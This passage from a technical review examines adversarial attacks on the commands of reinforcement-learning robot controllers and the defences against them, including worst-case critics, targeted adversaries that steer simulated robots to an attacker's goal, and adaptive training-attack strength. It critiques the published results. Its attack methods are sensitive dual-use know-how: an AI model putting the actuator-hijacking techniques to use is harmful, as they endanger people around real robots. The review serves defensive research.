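where a comes from the new policy and Q is the old policy's worst-case Q-function. Then the new policy's worst-case value is at least as high as the old one's in every state. The proof applies the inequality to the first step, then to the second, and so on until the new policy controls the whole episode. A program that alternates between evaluating a policy and choosing the best commands under this criterion therefore never makes the worst case worse, and it converges to the best policy.

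The last equation in the printed proof of convergence mistakenly lets the agent choose its command after seeing the perturbation, so the agent could cancel the perturbation. The result still holds when the agent has to choose first, because each round then multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most γ.

These guarantees require exact values, an exact search for the worst perturbation, and the best choice of policy in every state. A neural network trained on samples provides none of these. The theorems also assume that the budget is the same at every step and that the adversary sees the state but not the command sampled from a stochastic policy. Most importantly, they apply to a policy that maximises only the worst case, whereas OA-TD3 and OA-PPO also give weight to the return without an attack.

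### OA-TD3 step by step

OA-TD3 trains one actor, TD3's two ordinary critics and one worst-case critic. Like TD3, it computes its learning targets with slowly changing copies of the networks, which keeps the targets steady. Training repeats these steps:

1. The robot executes the actor's command plus exploration noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The program stores the state, command, reward and next state.
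2. The program draws 256 stored steps. For each one it computes the actor's command in the next state and adds some random noise, which gives a′.
3. It moves both ordinary critics towards the reward plus γ times the lower of their two estimates for (s′, a′).
4. It searches for the perturbation δ that most reduces the worst-case critic's estimate for (s′, a′ + δ), and moves that critic towards the reward plus γ times the reduced estimate.
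5. On every second round, it updates the actor to raise a weighted sum of the ordinary and worst-case values.
6. On the same rounds as the actor's updates, it moves the slow copies slightly towards the current networks.

The search in step 4 is the projected gradient descent from the Min-Q attack, applied to the worst-case critic:

δ ← clip( δ − (ε/K) · sign(∇Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)), −ε, ε )

Here Q_adv is the worst-case critic and K is the number of steps. The paper prints a plus sign instead of the minus, but a plus sign would find the most helpful perturbation.

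Because no adversary perturbs the robot's actions during training, the critic has little data on the commands it most needs to evaluate. With a budget of 0.2 on HalfCheetah, the worst perturbation may shift all six joints by 0.2 at once. Exploration noise shifts a given joint that far about 5 per cent of the time, but it shifts all six together only about once in 100 million steps, and a training run lasts about one million. Random commands at the start of training and commands from earlier versions of the actor supply some of the missing data, but the critic must extrapolate much of the rest from milder disturbances.

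### Balancing the two critics

The actor maximises

ω Q(s, μ(s)) + (1 − ω) Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ*)

where μ(s) is its command, δ* is the worst perturbation the search finds, and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The sum is roughly the return of a policy that expects an attack throughout an episode with probability 1 − ω and no attack otherwise.

Suppose the budget is 0.2 and the actor has to choose between two values of a single command, 0.8 and 0.2. A command of 0.8 is worth 10 without an attack, but some command between 0.6 and 1.0 is worth only 2. A command of 0.2 is worth 8, and no command between 0 and 0.4 is worth less than 7.

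| ω | Score of 0.8 | Score of 0.2 | Preferred command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 |
| 5/7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | Either |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

The bolder command scores 2 + 8ω and the safer one 7 + ω, so they are equal at ω = 5/7 and the safer one scores higher below that. Nie and colleagues tuned ω between 0.4 and 0.6 for each task. Throughout that range, the actor would give up 2 points of ordinary return to get 5 more points under attack.

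A ball that has to roll through a maze illustrates the same preference. TD3 found a route close to the walls, where a small disturbance can cause a collision, while OA-TD3 found one that stays farther from them.

The two critics often disagree about how to change the actor. OA-TD3 checks for this by multiplying their gradients, g and h. If the dot product g · h is negative, a step along one gradient reduces the other critic's value. The program then removes the conflicting part of each:

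g′ = g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h

h′ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g

For example, let g = (2, 0) and h = (−1, 1), so that g · h = −2. The formulas give g′ = (1, 1) and h′ = (0, 1). With ω = 0.5, the actor moves along (0.5, 1), which raises both the ordinary value and the worst-case value. A plain average of g and h gives (0.5, 0.5), which raises the ordinary value but leaves the worst-case value unchanged.

This technique, called gradient surgery, comes from work on training one network for several tasks. With it, ω no longer sets a fixed trade-off between ordinary and worst-case return. In the extreme case, where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and the actor stops changing, whatever ω is. An actor with a single adjustable number could therefore stop anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 in the example above. Exactly opposite gradients are unlikely in a large network.

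### What changes in OA-PPO

PPO makes a command more probable in proportion to its advantage A over the policy's average in that state. OA-PPO trains a worst-case critic on the same data and replaces the advantage with

ω A(s, a) + (1 − ω) Q_adv(s, a + δ*)

The rest of the policy update, including PPO's limit on changes in probability, stays the same. The search for δ* starts from the command the policy drew, so in practice OA-PPO trains the policy to withstand an adversary that sees that command. This adversary is stronger than the one in the theorems.

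OA-PPO doesn't project gradients. Nie and colleagues consider projection unnecessary because they think gradients conflict only when the policy is deterministic. This is doubtful, since the update still adds a gradient from the advantage to one from the worst-case critic, and these can also point in opposing directions.

The two terms are also on different scales, because only the advantage averages zero in each state. If the worst-case value is 200 for every command in some state, the formula makes whichever command the policy drew more probable, whether it was good or bad. These effects cancel over many draws but make each update noisier. Subtracting the state's average worst-case value would remove the problem, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

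### The tests

Nie and colleagues trained every method with at least ten random seeds. For their own methods, they tuned the training budget between 0.1 and 0.3 for each task. They tested the policies under five conditions: no attack, random perturbations, full-size perturbations with random signs, the Min-Q attack, and Min-OA-Q, their name for an attack that follows a worst-case critic. Min-OA-Q was the most harmful in almost every case.

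Min-OA-Q attacks a finished policy by training a new worst-case critic for it and searching for each perturbation with 30 gradient steps. The new critic learns while its own attacks are being executed, unlike the critic inside OA-TD3, so its data include the states that an attacked robot reaches. The attack therefore does not depend on errors in the critic used to train the policy.

Each cell in the next table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the return under Min-OA-Q. "Noise" is TD3 trained with random perturbations of its commands. For the NR/PR-MDP column, Nie and colleagues chose the better of the two methods' scores separately for each task and attack.

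| Task | TD3 | Noise | NR/PR-MDP | OA-TD3 without projection | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 5,330 → 2,130 | 705 → 56 | 5,587 → 2,127 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 → 740 | 3,830 → 1,064 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,227 → 1,068 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,887 → 778 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,073 → 812 | 3,618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 11,167 → 2,902 | 1,461 → 676 | 10,458 → 2,954 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

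OA-TD3 has the highest score in every cell, but its advantage over standard TD3 under the strongest attack is large only on Ant. On Walker2d it scored 1,172 against 1,070 for the game-based methods, with reported uncertainties of 317 and 229, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

Under Min-OA-Q, OA-TD3 still lost 54 per cent of its return on Ant and about three quarters on the other tasks. On HalfCheetah it lost 73 per cent, slightly more than standard TD3's 70 per cent. It scored higher than TD3 under attack on that task because it ran faster to begin with.

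OA-TD3 protected much better against weaker attacks. Under the myopic Min-Q attack, it scored 4,006 on Walker2d, while standard TD3 scored 1,938. On Hopper, the scores were 2,554 and 1,110.

The size of the attack matters just as much. Nie and colleagues trained OA-TD3 on Walker2d with a budget of 0.2 and ran Min-OA-Q against it with four different budgets:

| Test budget | TD3 | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|
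| 0.1 | 2,492 | 4,099 |
| 0.2 | 740 | 1,172 |
| 0.3 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 351 |

When attacks had half the budget used in training, OA-TD3 kept 87 per cent of its unattacked return, and standard TD3 kept 63 per cent. When attacks had the full training budget, OA-TD3 kept only 25 per cent. Training against attacks of a given size may therefore not be enough to keep a robot working under them. Increasing the attack budget in training did not solve this. For a test budget of 0.2, training budgets between 0.20 and 0.25 gave the best results. Other researchers change the budget during training.

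The PPO results are similar. "Ordinary critic" is a version of OA-PPO that replaces the worst-case critic with an ordinary Q-function, so it accounts for an attack on the current command but not on later ones.

| Task | PPO | Noise | Ordinary critic | OA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,964 → −114 | 2,760 → 58 | 2,803 → −40 | 3,135 → 523 |
| Walker2d | 4,324 → 1,319 | 4,366 → 899 | 3,993 → 1,415 | 4,705 → 1,936 |
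| Hopper | 3,180 → 1,473 | 3,108 → 1,773 | 3,240 → 1,852 | 3,413 → 2,575 |

OA-PPO succeeded most clearly on Hopper, where it kept three quarters of its return under the strongest attack, whereas on Ant it kept a sixth. Nie and colleagues highlight Walker2d, where OA-PPO scored 37 per cent more than the best alternative, but that gap of 521 is only about one standard error.

The version with an ordinary critic did only slightly better than plain PPO on Ant and Walker2d. Accounting for later attacks therefore seems to matter more than accounting for one on the current command, though the uncertainties on Walker2d are large.

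The new methods require substantially more computation. OA-TD3 took 5.4 hours to train on Walker2d, compared with 1.9 hours for TD3 on the same hardware, mainly because the search for perturbations is slow. OA-PPO took 3.1 hours, compared with 1.6 for PPO. But the new methods learned more from each step. On Walker2d, OA-TD3 matched TD3's final return without attacks after about 500,000 steps, or 2.7 hours.

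### How much random noise achieves

Training with random noise is the obvious alternative that takes less computation, but Tan and colleagues' experiment did not include it. Under Min-OA-Q, noise training raised TD3's score on Ant from 719 to 2,130, two thirds of OA-TD3's improvement. It achieved three quarters of that method's improvement on Walker2d and about half on Hopper. On HalfCheetah it made no difference under this attack, although it raised the return without an attack by 1,422.

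Training with noisy commands can help because the critic learns the average return over a range of commands around the policy's own, so it gives a low value to a command if nearby ones perform badly. A worst-case critic instead estimates the return for the worst command in that range. The two criteria agree when much of the range is bad, but differ when only a small part is, because random noise rarely samples that part.

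Standard TD3 already includes a form of noise training. When it updates the critic, it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, which equals the attack budget on most tasks. The critic therefore estimates the return of a policy whose later commands are all noisy. This may explain why random perturbations reduce the TD3 policy's return on Walker2d by less than 1 per cent.

Noise training was less reliable with PPO. It slightly raised the score under Min-OA-Q on Ant and Hopper but lowered it on Walker2d, from 1,319 to 899. The noise was also milder than the attacks because it was uniform, so its average size was only half its limit. Training with full-size perturbations of random sign would have been a stronger baseline.

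### What the gradient projection contributes

Without the projection, OA-TD3 loses nearly all of its advantage over noise training under the strongest attack. The two methods score 2,127 and 2,130 on Ant, 1,068 and 1,064 on Walker2d, 812 and 778 on Hopper, and 2,954 and 2,902 on HalfCheetah. Under Min-Q, the worst-case critic still helps on Ant and Walker2d, but on Hopper the version without projection scores 1,025, below even standard TD3.

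The projection also raised the unattacked return on every task, by between 498 and 1,630 points. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that conflicting gradients hinder both objectives, and conclude that robustness and efficient learning are compatible. The second conclusion is less certain because OA-TD3 has a third critic and two settings tuned for each task, and either could improve ordinary performance without the worst-case objective. They did not test a version with the budget set to zero, which would have removed the attack but kept the extra critic and the projection.

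### Why the game-based methods did so badly

The scores of NR-MDP and PR-MDP are hard to reconcile with the 2019 results, in which both usually beat DDPG even without a disturbance. On Ant, the better of the two scored 705 without an attack, about an eighth of TD3's score. The lack of an optimised attack in the 2019 tests cannot explain this discrepancy, because the policies performed poorly even without an attack.

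The settings may be part of the reason. Nie and colleagues state in their appendix that they used the original paper's recommended settings, which Tessler and colleagues had chosen on Hopper. In the retest, the game-based methods did best on Hopper, reaching 91 per cent of TD3's unattacked return, compared with 66 per cent on Walker2d, 15 per cent on HalfCheetah and 13 per cent on Ant. By contrast, Nie and colleagues tuned OA-TD3's budget and its weight ω for every task.

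The underlying algorithm may also matter. The original methods extend DDPG, but the appendix does not state whether the retest used DDPG or TD3. If it used DDPG, the comparison with TD3 partly measures the difference between those two algorithms. If it used TD3, the old settings may not have suited it.

The benchmark *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, June 2024) shows that NR-MDP can learn these tasks. It built NR-MDP on TD3, trained it for five million steps with ten seeds, and tested each policy against the adversary it had trained with. NR-MDP scored 5,580 on Ant, 10,990 on HalfCheetah, 3,140 on Hopper and 5,170 on Walker2d. Even under attack, its scores on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are far above the retest's unattacked returns, while the Hopper score differs by only about 10 per cent.

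Training time could account for some of the difference, since the TD3 settings in the 2025 experiments specify one million steps. Zouitine and colleagues found that RARL, whose adversary pushes on the body, learned slowly and settled only near the end of its five million steps. They tested the NR-MDP agent against the adversary it had trained with and did not optimise a new one, so their results do not show that it resists a strong attack. In the same benchmark, NR-MDP did worse than plain TD3 in the worst case when masses and friction changed.

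Another possible cause is that training gets stuck. Kamalaruban and colleagues showed in 2020 that gradient training of two players can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. They argued that the chance of avoiding such points shrinks exponentially with the number of directions in which they can occur. In their example, the players stayed stuck even with exact information about the curvature. A worst-case critic avoids this particular problem because it has no adversary network. Instead, the program searches from scratch for a new perturbation in every state.

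Even a well-trained NR-MDP policy would have faced an unfamiliar attack in these tests. With the recommended α of 0.1, the training adversary can move a command of 0 by at most 0.1, while the test attack can move it by up to 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on the other three tasks.

The game-based methods withstood Min-Q well on the tasks they did learn. They lost 9 per cent of their return on Walker2d and 17 per cent on Hopper, while OA-TD3 lost 15 and 29 per cent. The retest is therefore good evidence against using the 2019 settings unchanged, but weak evidence that learning a worst-case critic is better than training an adversary.

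### An attack from the same family as the defence

The strongest attack in these tests uses the same Bellman operator as the defence and nearly the same gradient search. Training a new critic for each policy prevents some errors from carrying over, but it cannot reveal a weakness that both critics share. For example, both searches may stop at a mildly harmful perturbation and miss a much worse one further away, so the policy would remain vulnerable and the test would not detect it. Similarly, some defences for image classifiers withstood their designers' own attacks but failed against others.

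Nie and colleagues describe how to train an adversary by reinforcement learning against a fixed policy, but they do not report attacking their policies with one. They also do not test the look-ahead attack, which can save its budget for the moments when attacking does the most harm. The policies' returns under Min-OA-Q are therefore upper bounds on their returns against the best possible attacker.

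A more recent result raises the question of where the worst-case critic should be used. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studied a defence against observation attacks that uses worst-case values both to train the Q-function and to choose actions after training. It tested the two uses separately on small grid worlds and a pole-balancing task. Most of the protection came from choosing actions by their worst-case value after training. The worst-case training target added a smaller gain on one of the tasks.

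The PPO comparison with an ordinary critic suggests that the training target matters more under action attacks on walking robots. OA-TD3 and OA-PPO use the worst-case critic only during training, and afterward the actor alone chooses each command. A deployed controller could keep the critic and search at every step for the command with the best worst-case value. This would take more computation while the robot is moving, and Venkatesh and colleagues found that choosing actions this way can be too cautious when nobody is attacking.

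## Attackers that steer a controller to a goal of their own

A targeted action attack alters a controller's commands to bring about an outcome the attacker has chosen, such as a delivery robot arriving at the attacker's address. The attacks described so far are meant to lower the controller's return through any kind of failure.

A defence that aims to preserve the return covers only part of this threat. A policy that keeps a high return under the worst attack of a given size also keeps a high return under a targeted attack of the same size. But the attacker's goal may involve behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. If a robot earns reward only for reaching its destination, an attacker could steer it through a restricted area on the way with little effect on its return.

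Several papers study targeted attacks that alter a controller's observations. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) gives the example of an attacker who perturbs the sensor of a vehicle carrying goods from a seaport to a sorting centre, so that the goods end up at the attacker's property. *RAT* (2024) uses human preferences to define the behaviour its adversary should induce, and *SEBA* (2025) alters a policy's observations to push one of its commands into a chosen range. The attack in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces actions instead, but during learning, so that the agent adopts the attacker's policy.

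In 2020, Lee and colleagues studied targeted attacks on the commands of a trained controller, in the same paper where they argued that feedback tends to correct for action attacks. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues presented the work in 2021 at ICCPS, a conference on cyber-physical systems, as *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

### A second learner at the controller's output

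Following a gradient through the controller's own network is of little use here. The network encodes which commands serve the controller's goal, and nothing about which ones would serve the attacker's. Lee and colleagues therefore train a second policy, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The controller stays fixed and forms part of the adversary's environment. Each training step works as follows:

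1. The controller reads the state and draws a command a.
2. The adversary reads a and the distance to its own goal, and draws a perturbation δ. In one version it also reads the controller's state.
3. The simulator executes a + δ.
4. The adversary receives its own reward, which PPO uses to update it from time to time.

Until the robot reaches the attacker's goal, the reward is

dₜ₋₁ − dₜ − I

where d is the distance to that goal, and I is 1 if the robot is at the controller's goal and 0 otherwise. On arrival at the attacker's goal, the reward is 1. Apart from discounting, the differences in distance add up to the total progress, so moving the robot back and forth earns nothing. The game is not zero-sum, because a robot that gets stuck halfway is a failure for both sides.

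To train the adversary, the attacker needs a working copy of the controller and a simulator, but not the network's weights. During the attack, the adversary has to read and change the commands. It can steer the robot to a new goal without further training because the distance to the goal is one of its inputs. But Lee and colleagues expect it to work poorly if the owner substantially retrains the controller. They state no limit on the size of δ, which makes their results hard to compare with those for attacks of a known size.

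### Two robots and two goals

The experiments use modified tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments introduced by Ray, Achiam and Amodei in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The Point robot has one command for moving forwards or backwards and another for turning. The Car robot has two independently driven wheels and has to coordinate them to move and to turn. All commands range from −1 to 1. In the original task, the robot drives to a goal, which moves to a new place when the robot reaches it.

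Lee and colleagues added a second goal for the attacker. Whenever the robot reaches either goal, the simulator draws a new pair, so a 1,000-step episode can include many arrivals. For each robot, they trained five controllers from different random seeds. They then trained adversaries against these controllers for five million steps and tested each adversary for ten episodes. The table shows the average number of arrivals per episode when the two goals were at least 0.5 apart.

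| Robot | What the adversary saw, besides the distance to its goal | Attacker's goals | Controller's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Command and state | 6.22 | 2.66 |
| Point | Command only | 11.12 | 0.78 |
| Car | Command and state | 1.46 | 3.62 |
| Car | Command only | 5.46 | 4.74 |

The adversary did better when it saw only the command than when it also saw the state. Lee and colleagues suggest that the command is enough to compute a good perturbation, and that the state only adds noise to the adversary's learning.

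The noise must be a training problem, because an adversary that sees the state could in principle learn to ignore it. The individual runs fit this explanation. On Point, four of the five adversaries that saw only the command learned to earn high rewards, compared with two of the five that also saw the state. On Car, two of the command-only adversaries succeeded, compared with one that also saw the state. The averages therefore depend heavily on how many runs succeeded, and longer training might close the gap. These results do not show that a controller is safer when an attacker can read its sensors.

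Tapping the actuator channel can be enough for an attacker to steer the robot. But the adversary still has to know where its goal lies relative to the robot, which a real attacker would have to measure. Distance alone would not show which way to turn. Lee and colleagues also use the word "distance" for lidar readings, which do show direction, so their adversary probably knew the direction to its goal as well.

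### Three ways to train against the adversary

To test defences, Lee and colleagues picked five controllers that had proved vulnerable and compared three training schemes:

- **Both from scratch:** a new controller and a new adversary learn together.
- **New controller, fixed adversary:** a new controller learns while a trained adversary attacks it.
- **Fine-tuning:** a trained controller continues learning while a trained, fixed adversary attacks it.

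Only fine-tuning made the controller more robust. Lee and colleagues had warned that training both the controller and the adversary from scratch might not converge, because each policy keeps changing the other's environment. That cannot fully explain the result, because Pinto and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues had already trained both from scratch with some success. But their adversaries had limited force or a small share of control, while this one had no stated limit.

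A new controller facing a trained adversary may fail too often to learn, like an untrained network trying to balance a pole. A trained controller can already reach its goal, so it only has to learn to overcome the interference.

Each cell in the next table gives the average arrivals per episode before and after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues don't name the robot in the text, but it is more likely to be Car, because they trained many more controllers for it.

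| Minimum distance between goals | Attacker's goals | Controller's goals under attack | Controller's goals without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.82 → 6.04 | 0.96 → 5.72 | 11.5 → 9.44 |
| 1.0 | 10.6 → 5.68 | 0.80 → 5.48 | 11.3 → 9.18 |
| 1.5 | 10.1 → 5.10 | 0.66 → 5.38 | 10.9 → 8.88 |

Before fine-tuning, the attacker had almost complete control over where the robot went. At the shortest distance, the attack redirected the robot without slowing it down much. The robot made 10.82 trips per episode to the attacker's goals, compared with 11.5 to its own goals when nobody attacked it.

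Fine-tuning cut the attacker's successes by 44 to 50 per cent, depending on the distance. It also reduced nominal performance by 18 or 19 per cent, which Lee and colleagues describe as a slight decrease.

Fine-tuning worked for three of the five controllers and failed for the other two, so the averages describe neither group well. If the two failures still made about 10.8 trips per episode to the attacker's goals, the other three must have made about 2.9 each to bring the average down to 6.04. By the same reasoning, the three successful controllers reached their own goals about nine times per episode under attack. These rough estimates suggest that fine-tuning gave strong protection when it worked and little otherwise. An engineer would therefore have to test each controller after training and discard the failures.

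Lee and colleagues suspect that the adversary was too strong for the two controllers that failed to improve, and left them no useful signal to learn from. They propose a curriculum in which the attacks grow stronger on a fixed schedule.

Training against one fixed adversary could teach a controller to exploit patterns in that adversary's attacks and leave it vulnerable to a new one. Lee and colleagues checked for this in their supplement by training new adversaries against the fine-tuned controllers. The three controllers that had improved remained robust, while the other two remained vulnerable. This is better evidence of robustness than Tan and colleagues had for their Lunar Lander policies, which were tested only against the type of attack used in training.

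The check is still limited, because the new adversaries pursued the same kind of goal with the same learning algorithm, and a failed PPO run doesn't prove that no harmful attack exists. On Car, three of the first five command-only adversaries had failed even against ordinary controllers. The later failures are more informative here, though, because adversaries had beaten all five controllers before fine-tuning.

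### Why extreme commands make steering harder

Some controllers resisted the attack without any special training. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained another 15 controllers for the Car robot, each with its own adversary that saw only the command. They counted how often each of the 20 controllers issued a command of exactly −1 or 1. The more often a controller did so, the less reward its adversary earned.

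The three controllers that became robust through fine-tuning also issued many more extreme commands after it. Lee and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on observation attacks, in which policies that responded smoothly to their observations were more robust.

They don't explain how extreme commands protect a controller. The protection may come from the simulator clipping commands at the actuators' limits, but this is an inference, not a finding of the paper. zifanwu (2024), in *CAL*, published a copy of Safety Gym's code with a method for safe reinforcement learning. The step function in that copy clips any incoming command to the permitted range before the robot executes it.

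If an attacker can change a command by at most b, the executed command lies between a − b and a + b, cut off at −1 and 1:

| Controller's command | Executed command, b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |

With b = 1, an attacker can change a command of 0 to any other command. It can't raise a command of 1, and can at most lower it to 0. If the Point robot turns left at full strength, the attacker can stop the turn but can't make the robot turn right, and it needs such reversals to take the robot somewhere else.

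This protection disappears at b = 2, where the attacker can replace any command with any other. Controllers with extreme commands did resist, so the adversaries probably used smaller perturbations, even though the paper sets no limit.

The mechanism also depends on clipping, which lets extreme commands shrink the adversary's options. An NR-MDP instead averages the two players' commands, so an adversary with weight α can always move the result across a range of width 2α, whatever the controller commands.

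Clipping would protect a robot better against being steered than against being stopped. With b = 1, the attacker can reduce every command of 1 or −1 to zero and leave the robot without power. This would be very effective at lowering the return, though it would do little to move the robot toward the attacker's goal. Lee and colleagues did not test their fine-tuned controllers against an attacker that only tries to keep the controllers from reaching their own goals.

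The correlation could also have arisen partly because extreme commands gave the adversaries less information. The adversaries in this part of the study saw the controller's command but not its state. If both commands are always −1 or 1, the adversary sees one of only four combinations, while intermediate values could also show how sharp a turn the controller has commanded. Repeating the comparison with adversaries that also see the state would help separate the two effects, if those adversaries could be trained successfully.

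### The cost of extreme commands

Standard training often produces extreme commands anyway. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trace this to the way tasks charge for control effort. A controller that switches between the two limits is called a bang-bang controller. In a simplified model with one command a, the best choice at each moment maximises

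k·a − c(a)

where k measures how much a unit of command improves future reward, and c is the charge for using it. Without a charge, the expression is a straight line in a, so the best command is −1 or 1 unless k is zero. If the charge is |a|, the best command is −1, 0 or 1, apart from ties. If it is a², the best command is k/2, up to the limits.

Seyde and colleagues tested the idea by replacing Gaussian policies with ones that could issue only the minimum or maximum of each command. Across four learning algorithms, including PPO, the restricted policies generally matched the originals on standard simulated tasks. Both kinds tolerated sensor noise, delays and dropped readings about equally well, so extreme commands gave no general advantage against disturbances. This fits a mechanism specific to altered commands, but Seyde and colleagues did not test attacks on actions.

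Lee and colleagues note that switching between extreme actions increases friction and fatigue in real machines and shortens the life of their parts. Simulated tasks rarely include these effects, so a controller can look robust in simulation and still be unsuitable for a real motor.

Penalizing large commands, the obvious remedy, may bring the vulnerability back. Suppose k = 0.6 and the attacker's budget is 1. Without a penalty, the controller commands 1, which the attacker can reduce only to 0. A penalty of a² lowers the command to 0.3, which the attacker can turn into −0.7.

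Penalties can also interfere with learning. When Seyde and colleagues penalised large or abrupt commands on a four-legged robot, the commands became smaller and smoother, but the robot scored lower on its original task. In tasks with rare rewards, Gaussian policies trained with a penalty learned to save effort and never found the reward. Lee and colleagues leave finding controllers that resist action attacks while moving smoothly to future work.

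## How strong the training attack should be, and when it should strike

A training attack that is too weak teaches the policy little, and one that is too strong removes the reward signal the policy learns from. Lee and colleagues suspected that such a strong attack had defeated two of their controllers.

A policy learns from differences in return between commands. Suppose that in some state, without an attack, command A earns a return of 100 and command B earns 60. Under a very weak attack they earn 99 and 59, so the policy learns the same preference as in ordinary training. Under an overwhelming attack both earn 12 because the robot falls either way, so the policy learns no preference. An attack of intermediate strength might lower A to 30 and B only to 50, and the policy would then learn to prefer B, which ordinary training doesn't teach.

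The useful strength of a training attack changes as the policy improves and differs between states. A robot on open ground can recover from a push that would send it over the edge if it were near a ledge.

### A weak and a strong adversary compared

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) demonstrated the dilemma in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*. They used an NR-MDP, in which the robot executes a weighted average of the agent's and the adversary's actions, and built it on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm similar to TD3 that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. They compared adversaries with 20 per cent and 1 per cent shares of control on three MuJoCo tasks.

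The strong adversary greatly reduced the return on Hopper and HalfCheetah in the training environment, while the weak one left it about the same as without an adversary. Liu and colleagues define this return to include the effect of the adversary's interference, so part of the drop may come directly from that interference rather than from worse learning.

When body masses changed, the policies trained against the strong adversary did better on most tasks, as measured by the share of its normal-mass return that each policy kept. On this measure, a policy whose return falls from 2,000 to 1,800 (90 per cent) beats one whose return falls from 3,000 to 2,400 (80 per cent), even though the second still has the higher return.

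The return in the training environment generally fell, though not steadily, as the adversary's share rose from 0 to 20 per cent. Tessler and colleagues had found similarly erratic NR-MDP results in their 2019 sweep on Hopper. A designer therefore can't find a good share by testing two or three settings and interpolating.

### Strength that adjusts during training

To avoid this search, Liu and colleagues let the adversary's share ε change throughout training. Their method, A2P, starts at ε = 0.1. At each step it measures the distance d between the agent's action a and the adversary's action b, and compares d with a running average m of earlier distances:

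ε ← ε + c · sgn(m − d) · σ(|m − d|)

m ← βm + (1 − β)d

The robot then executes (1 − ε)a + εb. The constant c sets the size of the adjustments, and β sets how slowly the average moves. The function σ is probably the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive inputs. If so, any difference between d and m, however small, moves ε by at least half of c.

Liu and colleagues write that they weaken the attack when the adversary's action is close to the agent's. But their formula strengthens the attack in that case, because it raises ε when the distance between the two actions is below the recent average.

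Raising ε when the two actions come closer keeps the perturbation at a steadier size, which is a sensible reason to prefer the formula's direction. The adversary moves the command by ε times d, the distance between the actions. If ε = 0.1 and d = 2, the command moves by 0.2. If d falls to 1, the movement halves unless ε doubles.

Neither version uses the return, and ε depends only on the distance between two actions. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes A2P as strengthening the attack when the agent performs well, but that distance can be unrelated to performance. In Lunar Lander, for instance, two very different main-engine commands can both leave the engine off.

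Liu and colleagues trained A2P for one million steps with five seeds on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Its learning curves stayed close to those of plain SAC on most tasks, while those of NR-MDP training with a fixed share were lower. They then tested the policies on each task under 121 combinations of mass and friction. A2P did best on all four tasks, most clearly on Hopper and Walker. It also did better than a version that drew ε at random in each training epoch.

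Although the adversary altered actions during training, none of these tests attacked the actions of the finished policies. The one test with an attacker used observation attacks on Hopper, to check how much the choice of β matters:

| β | Return without attack | Return under observation attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,678 | 1,590 |
| 0.1 | 2,858 | 2,420 |
| 0.3 | 2,737 | 2,292 |
| 0.5 | 3,043 | 2,621 |
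| 0.7 | 2,894 | 2,328 |
| 1.0 | 2,972 | 2,566 |

The last row casts doubt on whether adapting ε helps at all. With β = 1, the average m stays at its starting value of zero, so m − d is always negative. Unless c is tiny, the printed formula lowers ε to zero early in training and leaves ordinary SAC. Yet this setting scored almost as well as β = 0.5, the value Liu and colleagues chose, and most of the standard deviations are several hundred points. If their program follows the printed algorithm, the adversary contributed little to these scores. The rule in their explanation has the opposite sign, which would have raised ε to 1 and left the agent with no control, so the good score also suggests that they ran the formula instead.

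### Raising the attack on a schedule

A curriculum starts with easy conditions and makes them harder during training. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) tested curricula that varied how often actions were perturbed but kept the size of the perturbation fixed. They started with policies already trained on recordings of expert behaviour and fine-tuned them in simulation with TD3.

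Ayabe and colleagues multiplied each command by its own factor, which stayed the same for a whole episode. The factors ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and from 0.5 to 1.5 for Ant. This perturbation cannot change a command of zero and does not respond to what the robot is doing, so it resembles badly calibrated motors more than an attacker watching the robot. To find harmful factors, they used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidates, combines them, and retains the best. They ran the search against the original policy before fine-tuning began, which is faster than searching during training, but the attacks do not adapt as the policy learns.

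The probability of a perturbation, q, followed one of three rules. It stayed fixed, rose at a constant rate, or changed with the policy's score:

q ← q + η(R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁)

Here R̄ₙ is a smoothed score from the latest evaluation, which the program runs under attack at the current q, and η is a step size. The program keeps q between 0 and 1. Apart from those limits, the changes add up to

q = q₀ + η(R̄ₙ − R̄₀)

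so the attack rate depends only on how far the smoothed score has moved from its starting value, not on how long training has lasted. If the score is a fraction of an expert's and η = 1, an improvement from 0.6 to 0.9 raises q by 0.3. If the extra attacks then lower the score, q falls again.

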